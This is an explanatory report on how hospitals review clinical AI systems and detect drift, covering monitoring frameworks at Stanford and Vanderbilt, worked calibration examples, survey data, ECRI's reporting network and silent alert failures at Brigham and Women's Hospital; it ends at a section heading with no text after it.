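# How hospitals review clinical AI and track drift in models that keep learning

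## What clinical AI does, how it drifts and what a review checks

A clinical AI system is software that uses patient data to predict, detect, recommend or write something that staff use in care. Hospitals use these systems on wards, in radiology departments and in outpatient clinics. Many draw on the electronic health record, the database that holds each patient's notes, test results and orders. A system that works well when a hospital first starts using it can work badly two years later, even if no one has changed its code. The patients, scanners, treatments or the way doctors record information may have changed in the meantime. Drift is a change in a system's inputs, outputs or accuracy compared with an earlier reference period. Because of drift, some hospitals hold a periodic review, a scheduled check of what a system puts out, how well it performs and whether it should stay in use.

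### Four kinds of system

The oldest kind of clinical AI is the fixed rule, in which a person specifies a condition and how the computer should respond. For example, if a doctor orders penicillin for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy, the computer shows a warning. Fixed rules belong in the same reviews as other clinical AI, even though many people would not call them AI, because they depend on data that other departments control. If the pharmacy changes its code for penicillin and nobody edits the rule, the warning stops appearing, and staff rarely notice that it is missing.

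A predictive model turns a patient's data into a probability or a score. Epic, which sells health record software to hospitals, supplies one model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and another for general deterioration. Clinicians get the score immediately, but the hospital only learns later whether it was right. *Validation is not enough* (2026), a study of how clinical AI degrades after installation, puts the wait at days for deaths and days to weeks for sepsis, because someone first has to code the diagnosis or read the chart.

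Image readers do the same job on scans, slides and films. At the Montreal Heart Institute, three models run on every angiogram, an X-ray film of the heart's arteries. One, CathEF, estimates the share of blood in the heart's main chamber that is pumped out with each beat. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) reports that CathEF first ran with its output hidden from clinicians, and the output appeared on their screens only later.

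The common example of a text generator in hospitals is a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the visit note, which the doctor corrects and signs. A note has no single right answer to compare it with, so the accuracy measures that suit other kinds of clinical AI work poorly here.

Hospitals use a good deal of clinical AI that no regulator has assessed. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counts about 1,450 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Congress has excluded several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device, including software that serves as a patient record and some decision support whose reasoning a professional can check independently. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device built on generative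 AI.

### Locked models and models that update

A model's parameters are the numbers that turn its inputs into an output. In a locked model, they stay fixed until someone releases a new version, so the same patient data should always produce the same result. The exception is a model that involves chance. Even a locked text generator can write two different notes for one conversation if it picks its words partly at random. A self-updating model is one that its owners or an automatic process refit on new data.

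Refitting can happen in stages or continuously, and the difference matters greatly to a reviewer. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, FDA scientists Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026) use "adaptive" for a model that its makers retrain in distinct stages. They might retrain it after performance falls, the inputs change in a known way or a large batch of new data arrives. For example, a hospital might refit its mortality model every January on the previous year's admissions. Between updates, the model behaves like a locked one, and the hospital can test the new version against the old before switching. A continuously learning model updates with each new sample, which leaves no obvious time for a test. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI*. They also count recalibration, which adjusts the predicted risks without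 retraining the whole model, as a periodic update.

Most medical AI in use is still effectively locked, meaning that it does not learn continuously, according to *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, an October 2026 review of AI in gynaecological cancer. Regulation is part of the reason. *Artificial intelligence for cardiac imaging is ready for widespread clinical use*, a 2025 debate between supporters and sceptics, noted that the FDA accepted updates planned in advance but not continuous learning. China's regulator forbids learning during use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (2026). A hospital model that "keeps learning" is therefore usually a series of locked versions.

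Locking a model fixes its formula, but the data that go into it can still change. In breast screening, for example, a software update to the mammography machines changed the images slightly, and the AI that read them began recalling three times as many women for further tests, even though nobody had altered the AI.

### Data drift and concept drift

That case appears in Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, a review in *BMJ Digital Health & AI* that sets out the consensus of an expert group convened by the UK's medicines and devices regulator. Their definitions use a little probability notation. Write X for the inputs a model receives, such as age, blood pressure or the pixels of a scan, and Y for the outcome it predicts. P(X) describes how common each combination of inputs is. P(Y|X) is the chance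 of the outcome for a patient with given inputs. Together they describe everything about the patients that matters to the model:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

Data drift is a change in P(X). It happened with the altered mammograms, and it also happens when a hospital starts admitting much older patients. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). Suppose a new drug halves deaths from pneumonia. A patient with the same age and oxygen level as one from last year is now more likely to survive, so a model trained on last year's outcomes will overestimate the risk of death. Concept drift can also occur when the disease itself stays the same. When hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international diagnosis codes, the definitions of some diseases changed, which also changed the labels, the recorded outcomes used to train and test models.

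Rotalinti and colleagues add a third type, target drift, for a change in P(Y), the overall frequency of the outcome. It is useful to track because it is easy to count. But P(Y) is P(Y|X) averaged over all the patients, so it can change only if the patients or the relationship between X and Y change. The group also classifies a changed alarm threshold as concept drift, which seems questionable because moving the threshold changes which patients the system flags but does not change P(Y|X).

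Data drift and concept drift need different remedies. After data drift, a model may still rank patients correctly while many more of them cross the threshold for treatment, and adjusting the threshold can be enough. After concept drift, the model is wrong about how patient data relate to outcomes, and someone has to recalibrate or refit it. Real events often cause both kinds of drift. Covid vaccination, for example, made infection both rarer and less deadly. The expert group considers it an unsolved problem to determine how much each kind contributes to a model's decline.

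### Accuracy on 1,000 invented patients

In this example, a hospital runs a predictive model on 1,000 patients, and 100 of them turn out to have the outcome. To keep the arithmetic short, the model assigns each patient one of only three risk values.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Had the outcome | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 150 | 60 | 90 |
| 10% | 250 | 25 | 225 |
| 2.5% | 600 | 15 | 585 |
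| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

The hospital flags anyone with a predicted risk of 15% or more, which here means the patients in the top row. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, which is 60 of 100, or 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag, which is 810 of 900, or 90%.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and what happens. The simplest check is the observed-to-expected ratio. The expected number of cases is the sum of all the predicted risks, here 150 × 0.40 + 250 × 0.10 + 600 × 0.025 = 100. The hospital observed 100 cases, so the ratio is 1. A ratio above 1 means the model predicts too few cases, and a ratio below 1 means it predicts too many.

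Discrimination depends only on how the model orders patients by risk. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table has 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. The model ranks 63,225 of them correctly and ties on 19,800. Counting each tie as half gives 73,125 out of 90,000, an AUROC of 0.81.

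Suppose the laboratory then installs a new analyser that reads one blood marker too high, and this doubles every predicted risk, to 80%, 20% and 5%. The patients, their outcomes and their order are unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.81. But the expected number of cases has risen from 100 to 200, and the observed-to-expected ratio has dropped to 0.5. The middle row is now above the 15% threshold, so the hospital flags 400 patients instead of 150. Sensitivity rises to 85%, which looks like an improvement on a dashboard, but specificity falls to 65%, and nearly four in five flags are false alarms.

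Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, show that a model can have a good AUROC and still give inaccurate probabilities. Their example is ADNEX, which estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They note that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged but steer women at extreme risk away from the surgery they need. Even unaltered, ADNEX had a very good AUROC of 0.91 among 894 women but an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.23, meaning there were 23% more cancers than it predicted.

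Calibration can also drift over time while AUROC barely changes. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (2026) applied a score fitted to 2015 survey answers, unchanged, to four later surveys. AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, while the observed-to-expected ratio rose from 0.825 in 2017 to 1.021 in 2021, then fell to 0.902 in 2023. Although these were survey respondents rather than hospital patients, *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (2026) found a similar pattern in an intensive care registry from Silesia, Poland, covering 2010 to 2020. A model carried forward to later patients still ranked them well, but its calibration shifted and it predicted too many deaths among some of them. Between the earlier and later years, 15 of the 37 adjusted links between patient characteristics and death changed significantly.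 These changes partly cancelled out, which limited their effect on the model. Re-estimating the baseline risk would correct most of the calibration error, but a hospital that monitored only AUROC would not have seen the need for it.

### What reviewers ask

Whatever steps a hospital follows, its reviewers want to know what the system produced, why, and whether the output or the reasons for it have changed.

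The first is mostly record-keeping. Reviewers need each output, the time it was produced, its inputs and the version of the model that was running. The Montreal platform, for instance, logs clinicians' feedback against a register of model versions. When outcomes arrive late, reviewers can still count how often an alert fires and how many input values are missing.

It is harder to establish why the software produced a given result. Reviewers can read a fixed rule, but for complex models, developers offer explanations that another program computes afterwards. One such method, SHAP, divides a prediction among the inputs that contributed to it. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026) reviews evidence that these explanations can mislead and can differ between nearly identical patients. Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that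 influenced an image reader, have the same weakness. *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) accepts heatmaps as an aid to finding errors but warns against treating them as faithful explanations. Reviewers can often establish more limited facts, such as that a blood test was missing and the software filled in a default value.

Something has always changed a little, so the difficulty is deciding when a change matters. Rotalinti and colleagues judge a drift by its velocity, magnitude, cause and impact. A gradual drift might take five to ten years and an abrupt one days or weeks. Magnitude has no universal unit. It can be measured as a fall in AUROC, a rise in calibration error or the number of patients whose treatment would differ. They want warning and action thresholds set in advance for whichever measure is used. Impact depends on what the tool is used for. A sudden,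 large drift in a triage tool may justify switching it off at once, while a slow, small one in a decision-support tool can wait for planned recalibration. Unexpected improvements are also worth checking.

The group gives no numbers, saying they depend on the clinical setting. Al-Horani and Tadesse propose a review if AUROC falls by more than 5%, or if the calibration slope, which shows whether predicted risks are too extreme or not extreme enough, is off by more than 20%. They leave each hospital to adjust these figures to its own patients. In the invented hospital above, the AUROC threshold would never have triggered a review.

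### From output back to training data

All of this assumes that the recorded outcome is a fair test of the prediction, but it may not be once clinicians act on the model. Say a sepsis model gives a patient a high score. A nurse sees the alert and calls a doctor, who starts antibiotics early, and the patient never develops sepsis. The record now holds worrying vital signs labeled "no sepsis". The next review counts that patient as a false alarm, and if the model is retrained on enough such cases, the new version will learn that those vital signs are harmless. This is a feedback loop, in which the model's output changes care or records and someone then uses those records to judge or retrain the model. The changed label is an example of label inversion, meaning that it differs from what it would have been without the model. Researchers have simulated repeated retraining on such records to measure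 the damage.

The loop can also make a model look better than it is. If doctors withhold a treatment because the software predicts that a patient will do badly, and the patient then does badly, the prediction goes into the record as correct. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues show that a model can harm patients in this way and still have good discrimination after deployment. They want evaluations to measure how a model changes treatment decisions and patients' outcomes, which comparing predictions with records cannot do.

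## How hospitals review their AI systems, and who is responsible

Stanford Health Care, Stanford University's hospital system in California, checks its clinical AI for system integrity, performance and impact. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework its staff use. For system integrity, they check whether the software runs without errors and whether changes elsewhere in the hospital's IT have disrupted it. For performance, they check whether its output stays accurate as medical practice changes. For impact, they check whether clinicians and patients still benefit from it.

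It makes sense to separate these because a system can pass on one and fail on another. The missing penicillin warning was an integrity failure that anyone counting the warnings could have found within days. A model that overestimates deaths after a new drug arrives has a performance problem, which can be detected only once outcomes are known. A sepsis alert can be accurate but have no impact if the nurses already knew which patients were sick.

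Stanford's staff write a plan for each system that sets out what will be measured, when it will be checked, who must act if it changes and what they should do. The framework starts from the action because a falling number on a dashboard is of little use if nobody has agreed how to respond. Keyes and colleagues admit that the effort and cost are a problem for hospitals with less money, and that parts of one organisation can define good performance in conflicting ways. An emergency department might count a sepsis alert as a success if it came before the antibiotics, while the quality office counts it only if a doctor later coded the diagnosis.

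Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville calls the same work algorithmovigilance. Embi (2024) models this on pharmacovigilance, the tracking of a drug's side effects after it goes on sale. Vanderbilt's tool is VAMOS, the Vanderbilt Algorithmovigilance Monitoring and Operations System, which combines dashboards with procedures for governing each model. *Human-Centered Design of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Monitoring System* (2025) describes how a team from several professions planned the tool and then ran nine participatory design sessions. DiMe, the Digital Medicine Society, reports that Vanderbilt found it harder to get someone to act on a problem than to detect one. So Vanderbilt also specified who investigates an anomaly, which might be caused by a flaw in the model or by a person misusing it.

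Vanderbilt's researchers are also running randomised trials, including one of AI decision support meant to prevent blood clots in hospital patients, according to Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative*. Such a trial avoids the feedback loop because it compares patients whose doctors had the model with similar patients whose doctors did not. If the model prompts a treatment that prevents a clot, the result counts as a benefit rather than a false alarm. Few hospitals could afford to run a trial for every tool.

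These accounts explain how the two programmes work but give little evidence of how many faults the programmes have caught or how much harm they have prevented. Such evidence is often scarce. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, which pools earlier reviews of the field, found limited mature evidence from systems in routine care.

### One system's review, from register to decision

The invented hospital sees 1,000 patients a month, and its model flags any patient with a 15% or higher risk of transfer to intensive care. Its review begins with a register of every clinical AI system in the hospital. The register must include fixed rules and any features a vendor has switched on inside the health record, or nobody will know to check them.

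Each entry needs an owner, and DiMe recommends a named steward for each model, with the stewards overseen by a board whose members come from clinical informatics, data, IT, and quality and safety. The hospital then assigns a risk tier based on how badly a wrong output could hurt someone and how soon staff would notice. A tool that fills gaps in a clinic timetable can wait a year for its next review, but one that decides which patients a nurse sees that night needs review sooner.

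*Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* argues that the hospital should write the monitoring plan before launch, and lists what the plan should include, from baseline performance to the criteria for going back to an older version. The plan for the invented model might read like this, with illustrative figures that do not come from any standard.

| Item | Entry |
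|---|---|
| Purpose | Prompts a nurse to reassess patients at 15% risk or more |
| Owner | Lead nurse for acute care, with a data analyst |
| Risk tier | High: a missed patient may deteriorate overnight |
| Baseline | Sensitivity 60%, specificity 90%, observed-to-expected ratio 1.0 |
| Automatic checks | Daily count of flags and of missing input values |
| Scheduled review | Every three months, and after any change to laboratory equipment |
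| Action thresholds | Weekly flags up or down by half; ratio outside 0.8 to 1.25 |
| Power to suspend | Owner, on one ward; chief medical officer, across the hospital |
| Fallback | Nurses' paper-based warning score |

The faulty laboratory analyser increased flags from 150 to 400 per 1,000 patients, so the weekly count would have crossed its threshold almost immediately. The observed-to-expected ratio would also have crossed its threshold, but only after the outcomes were known.

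A system may stay accurate across a whole organisation while it gets worse for one hospital, patient group or generation of equipment, as *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out. Suppose 100 patients go to intensive care in an ordinary month, and the model usually flags 60 of them, including six of the ten on dialysis. If a fault cuts the six to two, sensitivity among dialysis patients falls from 60% to 20%, but the hospital's overall sensitivity only falls from 60% to 56%, which looks like random variation.

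Splitting the figures by patient group makes them imprecise when a group is small. If the system flags six of ten patients who have the condition, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 26% to 88%. For a small group, reviewers can pool several months of data, which delays any warning, or they can read the patients' charts.

The measures also have to suit the way staff use the tool. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes a hospital readmission model that ranked patients reasonably well but was wrong about most of the patients it flagged as high-risk. If only one or two of every ten flagged patients are readmitted, a care team soon learns to ignore the flags.

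Reviewers can learn things from charts that they cannot learn from the database, such as whether anyone saw the alert or whether a diagnosis code is wrong. They should also read the charts of patients the model did not flag. The invented hospital has 850 such patients a month, 40 of whom end up in intensive care. A random sample of 50 of these charts would turn up two or three missed patients on average, but there is about an 8% chance that it would contain none. A small sample with no missed patients is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. It also helps if reviewers judge each case before they see the model's score, since the score may sway them.

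After the review, the board can keep the system, restrict it to the wards where it works, or suspend it. DiMe's escalation plan starts with pausing a system, then moves to recalibrating it and finally to retiring it. Marcus Schabacker, who runs the US patient safety nonprofit ECRI, wants hospitals to decide who has this authority before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) distinguishes between overriding one output, suspending the system across a unit, and declaring it safe to restart. It also suggests drills to test whether the arrangement works. The invented plan omits who may restart the model.

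Finally, someone has to record the decision, the evidence, the version of the model and the names of those who decided. A decision to do nothing also has to be recorded, because the next reviewers will need to know what their predecessors saw and accepted. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* warns that otherwise version records become patchy, and complaints from clinicians never reach the people with authority to change the software.

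### Finding out why a system gave an output

Suppose the model gave a man a 40% risk on Tuesday night and the nurse who examined him found nothing wrong. An investigator has to start from the inputs as they were that night, because the chart may have changed by Thursday as laboratories correct results and doctors add notes late. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) recommends logging inputs, outputs, system states and errors on a common clock, so that researchers can reconstruct what an algorithm did.

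With such a log, the investigator can run the same version of the model on the same inputs. If the result is again 40%, the software worked as built, and the problem is in the inputs, the model itself or the nurse's examination. If the result is different, something went wrong in the installation. Perhaps the hospital was running another version, or a program that prepares the data had changed. If the model's output is partly random, the investigator has to run it several times and check whether 40% falls within the usual spread.

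Reviewers next check each input against its source. They check whether the blood test belonged to this patient, whether the units were right, and whether the software filled in a default for a missing value. Such faults often lie outside the model. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* gives two examples from trials of phone apps that send health prompts and adjust themselves to their users. In the Oralytics trial, staff noticed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The learning algorithm was working correctly, but another program had not waited for all the backup schedules and had sent some people blank ones. The team recorded which participants and decisions the fault had affected, and anyone who later analyses the data will need that list. In the MiWaves trial, a cloud computer ran out of memory during the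 daily update and the algorithm crashed. When it restarted, it used the previous day's rules because nothing had marked the new update as successful.

If the inputs are sound, the investigator can look for patients who resemble this one but got a much lower score. The investigator can also use the software to create such a patient, for example by changing the man's lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply, from high to normal and running the model again to see how far the risk falls. This simple test is often enough to find the value that raised the score. It can mislead when the changed patient could not exist, such as someone with failing kidneys and perfect kidney tests, because the model was not trained on such patients and its score for them means little.

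SHAP, the method that divides a prediction among its inputs, does something similar in a systematic way. Suppose the model uses only lactate and blood pressure. Its average risk over all patients, with neither value known, is 10%. Knowing only the man's lactate raises the figure to 25%, knowing only his blood pressure raises it to 20%, and knowing both gives the 40%. SHAP works out what lactate adds in each possible order and takes the average:

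lactate's share = ½ × (25 − 10) + ½ × (40 − 20) = 17.5 percentage points

Blood pressure gets ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (40 − 25) = 12.5 points. The shares add up to 30 points, which is the difference between the average risk and this man's.

Each input's share of the score depends on how the program treats that input as "not known". It usually fills the gap with values from other patients, and different ways of choosing those patients give different shares. When two inputs rise and fall together, the split between them can be close to arbitrary. More importantly, the 17.5 points measure only how much the patient's lactate raised the model's score. A clinician has to use his chart to judge whether the lactate reading was right and whether high lactate should count for so much in a patient like him. Attributions are probably most useful when reviewed across many patients. For example, if missing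 values start to dominate the explanations for a whole ward, the hospital has found a data fault.

### Reviewing software that writes

None of this applies directly to a program that drafts visit notes, because a note has no single right answer. Reviewers therefore compare a sample of drafts with recordings or transcripts of the visits. They mark statements that nobody made, omissions that could affect treatment, and facts attached to the wrong person, such as a sister's breast cancer entered as the patient's own. Having two reviewers mark the same notes shows how much the grading depends on the reviewer.

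An easier measure is how much clinicians change the draft before they sign it, but it is hard to interpret. Few changes may mean that the notes are good or that nobody is reading them. Schabacker raises the same doubt about AI-assisted X-rays, where a hospital can require a clinician to look at each image without knowing how often clinicians catch serious errors this way. A hospital that relies on human checking has to audit the checkers, for instance by comparing their signed notes with the recordings.

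The vendor may also replace the product's underlying language model, the general system that generates its text, without changing the product's name or screen. A hospital can protect itself by requiring notice in the contract and by running a fixed set of test consultations every month and after each announced change. It should run each consultation several times, because the output can vary between runs, and have people grade the drafts without knowing which version produced them.

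*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) argues that hospitals should organise these checks around capabilities, such as summarising or translating, instead of around each product. One language model may summarise charts for the ward, draft discharge letters and answer patients' messages. If it gets worse at summarising and three departments each monitor their own tool, each sees a small problem that may not seem worth pursuing. A central team that tests summarising across all three is more likely to see how large the problem is. The paper also argues that hospitals should name the person who diagnoses a decline, and should require professionals to do high-impact tasks regularly without AI so that they can still judge its work.

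This approach seems a sensible way to spot shared faults, but it cannot replace checks on each product. A model can summarise well in general and still fail in a clinic where patients speak through an interpreter.

Reading notes by hand is slow, so hospitals and regulators are trying to automate part of the grading. Vanderbilt is developing V-CARES, a separate system for evaluating the output of medical language models. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the FDA has funded the company to develop a "jury" of language models that evaluates AI-written radiology reports, with a test on 1 million exams. Using several models should give more consistent grades than using one, but language models learn from much the same text, so they may make the same mistakes and agree on a wrong grade. Hospitals would still need radiologists to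 grade a sample of the reports.

The rules for such products are unsettled. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on topics including monitoring after launch. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers track drift and stability, while the organisations that use a professional tool evaluate its safety in their workflow. It says complaints and serious incidents are not a sufficient basis for monitoring. It also acknowledges that the two sides may be unable to share the data they would need, because one organisation holds the patient records and another has the knowledge of the model.

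### What US hospitals report doing

Most US hospitals that use predictive models say they evaluate them. In a 2025 paper in *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's 2023 information technology survey. They found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their health record system. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had done the same for bias. Hospitals were more likely to evaluate models locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger hospital systems or built their own models.

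The federal health IT office reported higher figures from the following year's survey. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, up from 66% in 2023. Of those hospitals, 82% said they evaluated it for accuracy, 74% said they evaluated it for bias, and 79% said they evaluated or monitored it after launch. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and a "yes" can mean a monthly review with chart reading or one look at a vendor's dashboard.

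Other evidence casts doubt on the high figures. In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, Yesil (2026) reported on a review, which he or she does not name, of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none of the studies described a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. Researchers who write up a tool's launch may leave out later oversight even where it exists, so the finding does not support Yesil's conclusion that oversight was "entirely absent". Still, its omission from all 12 studies suggests at least that researchers do not regard continuing oversight as part of the result.

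Suppliers rarely provide a plan for monitoring their tools either. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch.

### A job that nobody owns

Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, asked 21 people who work on AI in healthcare how they maintain it. Ten were clinical informaticists, who specialise in the use of data in medicine. The others were computer scientists, clinicians, and experts in law and ethics. Nearly all knew that models get worse over time, and most could describe a failure, but in almost every example somebody had discovered the failure by chance. One computer scientist recalled a laboratory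 system that produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

The chief medical informatics officer of a large academic medical centre said the centre had monitored nothing about five years earlier, then settled on a yearly check because that was better than none. Another informaticist described something much closer to Stanford's plans, with drift calculations, thresholds that allow for the season and even the day of the week, and retraining when a model crosses them. Some of the people who described good procedures admitted that these were procedures they would like to follow. Owens and colleagues found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan at any of the institutions, including large academic ones that build their own AI.

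When asked who should review the AI systems, the interviewees tended to name someone else. A machine learning researcher felt unqualified to supervise a model on the wards. Others suggested the hospital's IT department but said it was too busy keeping old software running. Many organisations leave the review to the doctor who reads the output, which one legal expert compared to a football team with "everybody off the field except the goalie". Individual clinicians can also miss patterns of failure. A nurse and a colleague may each notice, months apart, that a tool failed a patient from a small minority group, but neither sees enough such patients to recognise a pattern. When hospitals train engineers to look after models, the engineers often leave for better-paid jobs.

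Owens and colleagues explain the vacuum partly by "strategic ignorance", the idea that a hospital that does not look for failures cannot easily be held liable for knowing about them. Hospitals do have this incentive, but the interviews support the explanation only indirectly. Interviewees talked more about fear of being left behind, tight budgets and a task that fits no existing job. Those pressures would be enough to produce the same neglect even if nobody wanted to stay ignorant. The sample was also small and recruited partly through personal contacts and referrals, so the study cannot show how common the problem is. The study does offer an explanation of how a hospital can truthfully answer "yes" on a survey while its staff describe the checking as improvised.

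The most concrete remedy in the study came from an informaticist who proposed copying the rules for hospital laboratories. Under US law, each laboratory has a director who is responsible for its tests, files reports and faces inspections, even when the FDA has approved the test and another hospital has used it for years. The director can delegate the work but remains the single point of contact. This role is like that of the named owner in the Stanford and Vanderbilt programmes, with inspections added.

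The American Medical Association is one of several organisations that have tried to divide up responsibility for clinical AI. Its brief gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate duties (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls the present state an "accountability vacuum", meaning that organisations fail to assign responsibilities clearly or to carry them out, not that there is no law. Agyei proposes a framework that runs from monitoring to telling patients about errors and compensating them.

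The guidance with the strongest institutional backing comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems and technology companies. In September 2025 they jointly published seven elements of responsible use, including a governance structure, continuing quality monitoring, assessment of risk and bias, and voluntary, anonymised reporting of safety events. Hospitals are supposed to monitor a tool more closely the more directly it affects patient care, and to specify in their contracts what the vendor will monitor. The guidance is voluntary and did not create an accreditation standard. Hospitals would have a much stronger incentive to monitor their models if they could lose accreditation for failing to do so. The two bodies said that detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification would follow.

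### ECRI's reporting network and its FDA contract

A fault that looks like a one-off at one hospital may turn out to be recurring once several hospitals have reported it. ECRI (2026) announced on 25 August that its Problem Reporting Network would now specifically collect and investigate AI errors. The network has taken confidential reports about medical technology since 1972. ECRI's engineers and clinical specialists investigate each report and ask the hospital follow-up questions. If the fault could affect others, ECRI alerts manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

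ECRI had also surveyed 124 hospital leaders in quality, safety, risk and compliance. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 31% had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, confirmed that an error had reached a patient or influenced a decision. Another 35% were unsure, though the article describes them in one place as unsure whether errors had occurred and in another as unsure whether errors had reached a patient.

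That uncertainty limits a reporting network, which collects only the errors that someone has noticed. If a warning silently stops appearing, nobody has anything to report. ECRI also cannot calculate an error rate from the reports, because it does not know how many outputs were correct.

A second project might supply some of the missing figures. On 3 December 2026 ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. In the fullest description, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, Yesil (2026) writes that ECRI will form an advisory group of US hospitals, analyse about a year of data from devices in use, and publish dashboards and evaluation reports. Yesil calls this a nationwide surveillance system. Two weeks before the announcement, Schabacker described a more modest framework that ECRI would develop with the help of hospitals it was still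 looking for. Recruitment runs until March 2027. If the year of data starts only then, it will not be complete before the spring of 2028. The contract covers devices, so the many hospital models that fall outside the FDA's definition of a device may remain unmonitored.

### Yearly reviews, continuous checks and small hospitals

If a hospital reviews its AI system once a year, a fault that begins at a random moment will last six months on average before anyone looks, compared with about six weeks if the reviews are every three months. Dolin and colleagues criticise present monitoring as often "manual, sporadic, and reactive", and want to replace it with tests that have stated error rates.

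Continuous monitoring can reveal some faults sooner. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tested a platform that monitors radiology AI in real time, using a simulated clinical environment at two sites of Britain's National Health Service. The platform tracks the incoming data, the AI's results and how often radiologists agree with them. Leeds Teaching Hospitals, which piloted it, reports that clinicians at one site were accepting the AI's output with too little scrutiny. A yearly accuracy figure would not have revealed this. Radiologists in Leeds also continued to review cases at regular intervals. Human review is still needed because someone has to look at the scans to learn who was right when a radiologist and the AI disagree.

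Frequent automatic checks produce frequent false alarms, and staff who see too many will ignore the dashboard as readily as they ignore a sepsis alert that is often wrong. For most systems, the best approach is probably to combine daily automatic counts of inputs and outputs with scheduled reviews, by people, of outcomes, charts and benefit. A change in equipment, software or treatment should trigger an extra review.

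Staff time is the main expense. A hospital with 20 systems that spends two working days on each system's quarterly review needs 160 days a year, most of one full-time post, not counting the time needed to fix any faults. A small hospital also collects evidence more slowly. If it has a tenth of the invented hospital's patients, it needs ten months to collect the outcomes that the larger one collects in one, and a serious fault could continue for most of a year before the accuracy figures showed it clearly.

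The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) wrote to the FDA about how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. According to the trade magazine 24x7, it asked the agency to focus oversight on higher-risk devices and address the shortage of resources, particularly at rural hospitals and at safety-net hospitals, which treat many patients who cannot pay. Focusing on higher-risk devices saves work, but it does not help a rural hospital whose sepsis model is high-risk by any definition.

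Sharing the work would help more. Vanderbilt is offering VAMOS as an open-source platform, and the FAMOS design lets several hospitals compare an AI system's behaviour while each keeps its patient data in-house. One of the legal experts in the responsibility study described a weakness of pooled figures: developers monitor how a model performs at a large academic centre but have no idea how it performs in a community clinic in southern Idaho. The clinic cannot produce a precise AUROC of its own, but it can count its flags and missing values every day, which requires no outcome data and hardly any staff time.

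## Alerts that stopped working unnoticed at Brigham and Women's Hospital

A drug-safety reminder at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston went wrong in 2009, but the people responsible for it did not find out until 2013, when a researcher found the fault by accident. The hospital logged the alerts that its health record system displayed, so staff could have counted them daily. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated this fault and three others in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*. All four affected fixed rules in a record system that the hospital had built itself.

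The team read source code and logs and interviewed developers and users. To estimate the size of each fault, they fitted a trend line to the daily alert counts from before and after it, allowing for lower counts on weekends. They compared this line with the actual counts during the fault.

| Alert | What went wrong | Duration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code changed but the rule did not | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 alerts missing |
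| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two stray conditions to the rule | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing |
| All reminders | A software upgrade disrupted them | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |
| Antiplatelet drug for heart disease | A drug classification service failed | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

One alert can fire several times for the same patient, for instance whenever a new user opens the chart, so the number of patients was probably much smaller.

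### The amiodarone reminder

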